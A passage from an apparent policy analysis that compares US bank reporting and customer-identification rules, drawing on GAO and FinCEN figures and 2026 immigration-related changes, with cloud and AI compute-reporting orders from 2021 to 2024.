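Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN keeps these reports in a database that 464 agencies can search. In 2006, businesses filed just over 15 million cash reports, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008).

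Inflation probably contributed to the increase. The Treasury never raised the $10,000 threshold, which would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with prices. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift, because the same rule covered more ordinary transactions as money lost value.

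Businesses filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of them, or roughly 9 million, through FinCEN's portal during those years. That figure understates their use because nine federal agencies could also download the reports into their own systems, where FinCEN does not track what they do. GAO included data from agencies' internal systems for 2023 and found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports that year. GAO's review did not cover intelligence agencies.

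An unopened report may still be useful, since investigators might need it later and cannot know in advance which reports will matter. But the law is meant to collect highly useful information, and GAO concluded that the requirements did not fully meet that aim. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

FinCEN's figures are more favorable. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in 2025, and 91 percent of surveyed users who searched the database found the information valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But FinCEN warns that the survey's low response rate may make the results less useful. The search count is not strong evidence either, because a search can find nothing useful.

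The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators say they searched the database in 94 percent of their cases, but that only 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened in 2025 began with one of the reports. Of those investigations, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent with a cash report. Only about 1.1 percent of all new investigations therefore began with a cash report, although businesses filed more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports.

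Cash reports can still help once an investigation is under way. In about two-thirds of the new investigations, the main subject appeared in a cash report. Judging by these figures, though, a report based on suspicion seems much more likely to start a case than one triggered by a fixed amount of money. Biden's AI reports would have resembled cash reports in that a fixed amount of computing would have triggered them.

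It is harder to say how much crime the whole system prevents. GAO found in February 2024 that the government needed a consistent way to track the results of its work against illicit finance. The news site MeriTalk quotes another GAO finding, that law enforcement agencies usually do not record how useful the reports are, so FinCEN cannot pass that information on to banks.

The 2001 powers also remained in use after the immediate crisis. One of them lets investigators ask banks, through FinCEN, whether a suspect has an account. Of 1,065 such requests in 2025, 58 concerned terrorism and 1,007 concerned money laundering. Congress covered both from the start, but a law many people associate with terrorism is now used mostly against financial crime.

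### Immigration as a new purpose

In May 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury and bank regulators to consider stronger customer identification rules. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) gave them 180 days and directed them to consider the risks of foreign consular identity cards.

The Treasury widened its information-sharing program for banks the following month. In the Associated Press story *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown*, Sweet (2026) reports that banks had long been able to share information when they suspected money laundering or fraud. Now they could share it in real time, and the signs that might justify sharing included some historically tied to immigration status. One was an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who cannot get a Social Security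 number. A customer may have given the bank this number simply to open an account.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers" and that it asks them only to know their customers and report illicit activity. Sweet describes the changes as part of a push to remove undocumented workers from the banking system without explicitly requiring banks to do it. The May order did not require banks to collect citizenship information.

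FinCEN followed on 17 November with a proposed rule on checking business customers. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), the rule would specify what banks must learn about each beneficial owner, but would no longer make them repeat the check each time an existing customer opened a new account. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, said the proposal carried out part of Trump's May order. A note from the law firm WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), connects the changes to immigration status.

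Of all the changes to the bank rules, this one fits Koops's definition best. Immigration enforcement is a different purpose from catching money launderers, it can use information that banks already hold, and the Treasury presents it as normal work against crime. The fit is imperfect because the change is hardly imperceptible. Trump signed a public order, journalists reported the connection, and the November proposal is open for comment.

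### What the 2021 cloud order borrowed

Steptoe's lawyers saw a resemblance between Trump's cloud order and the bank rules, and the wording is similar too. Section 326 of the PATRIOT Act covers identifying bank customers, and section 311 covers special measures against foreign banks and jurisdictions.

| Subject | PATRIOT Act | 2021 order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | "Minimum standards" that apply "in connection with the opening of an account" | "Minimum standards" that apply "in connection with the opening of an Account" or the maintenance of one |
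| What the Secretary must consider | Types of accounts, methods of opening them and "identifying information available" | The same three things, in nearly the same words |
| Exemptions | For an institution or type of account, under "standards and procedures" set by the Secretary | For a provider, type of account or lessee, under "standards and procedures" set by the Secretary |
| Test for special measures | "Reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that there is a primary money laundering concern | "Reasonable grounds exist for concluding" that the order's hacking test is met |
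| Foreign cooperation | Any mutual legal assistance treaty, and American officials' experience in obtaining information | The same two factors |
| Cost to American companies | "Significant competitive disadvantage, including any undue cost or burden" | "Significant competitive disadvantage, including any undue cost or burden" |

Matches this close, in nearly the same order, are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The 2021 order evidently adapts the PATRIOT Act, replacing banks with cloud providers and money laundering with hacking.

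Section 326 covers anyone who opens an account, while Trump's order limited the cloud checks to foreigners. Banks must also compare customers with government lists of suspected terrorists and tell customers about the identity check, but the order requires neither. It does require records of internet addresses and connection times, which have no equivalent in section 326.

Four of section 311's five special measures require banks to keep records, file reports or identify the people behind certain accounts. The fifth lets the Treasury prohibit accounts or set conditions on them, and Trump's order kept only that one. In October 2025, FinCEN used section 311 to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, from American banks.

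The Commerce Department borrowed from the bank rules again when it drafted the 2024 cloud rule. Both require identification programs that give a company a "reasonable belief" that it knows who its customer is. The draft's 25 percent ownership test also matches one in the bank rules. Banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, while the draft proposed two years for cloud providers.

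Neither the 2021 order nor the two sections it copied has an equivalent of the automatic cash reports that banks file. The reports on AI training that Biden's 2023 order called for were much closer to those.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The wording of the bank and cloud rules is the best evidence for comparing them, but in both cases the government also added new duties without removing the old ones. The bank rules started with automatic reports and added identity checks three decades later, while the cloud rules added identity checks and reports in the opposite order.

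The $10,000 threshold also shows that the power to update a fixed limit does not help much if officials have no deadline for using it. The Treasury set the cash threshold by regulation and could have raised it at any time, but never did. Biden's instruction that the Commerce Department update its computing threshold as necessary has the same weakness.

The comparison is weak in other ways. Trump revoked Biden's AI reporting requirement by signing an order in 2025, but a president cannot revoke the main bank duties that way because Congress wrote them into statutes. The 1978 financial privacy law also expressly permits reports that federal law requires from banks, while the Stored Communications Act has no similar exception for the AI reports.

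Cloud providers would also have reported fewer people to the government than banks do. Anyone who deposits enough cash can appear in a bank report, while only a few foreign developers would have exceeded Biden's provisional computing threshold.

The main difference is that banks have carried out their duties for decades, while the cloud rule is not known to have gone beyond a proposal. GAO could count how many bank reports investigators opened, but no records have been collected under the 2021 order.
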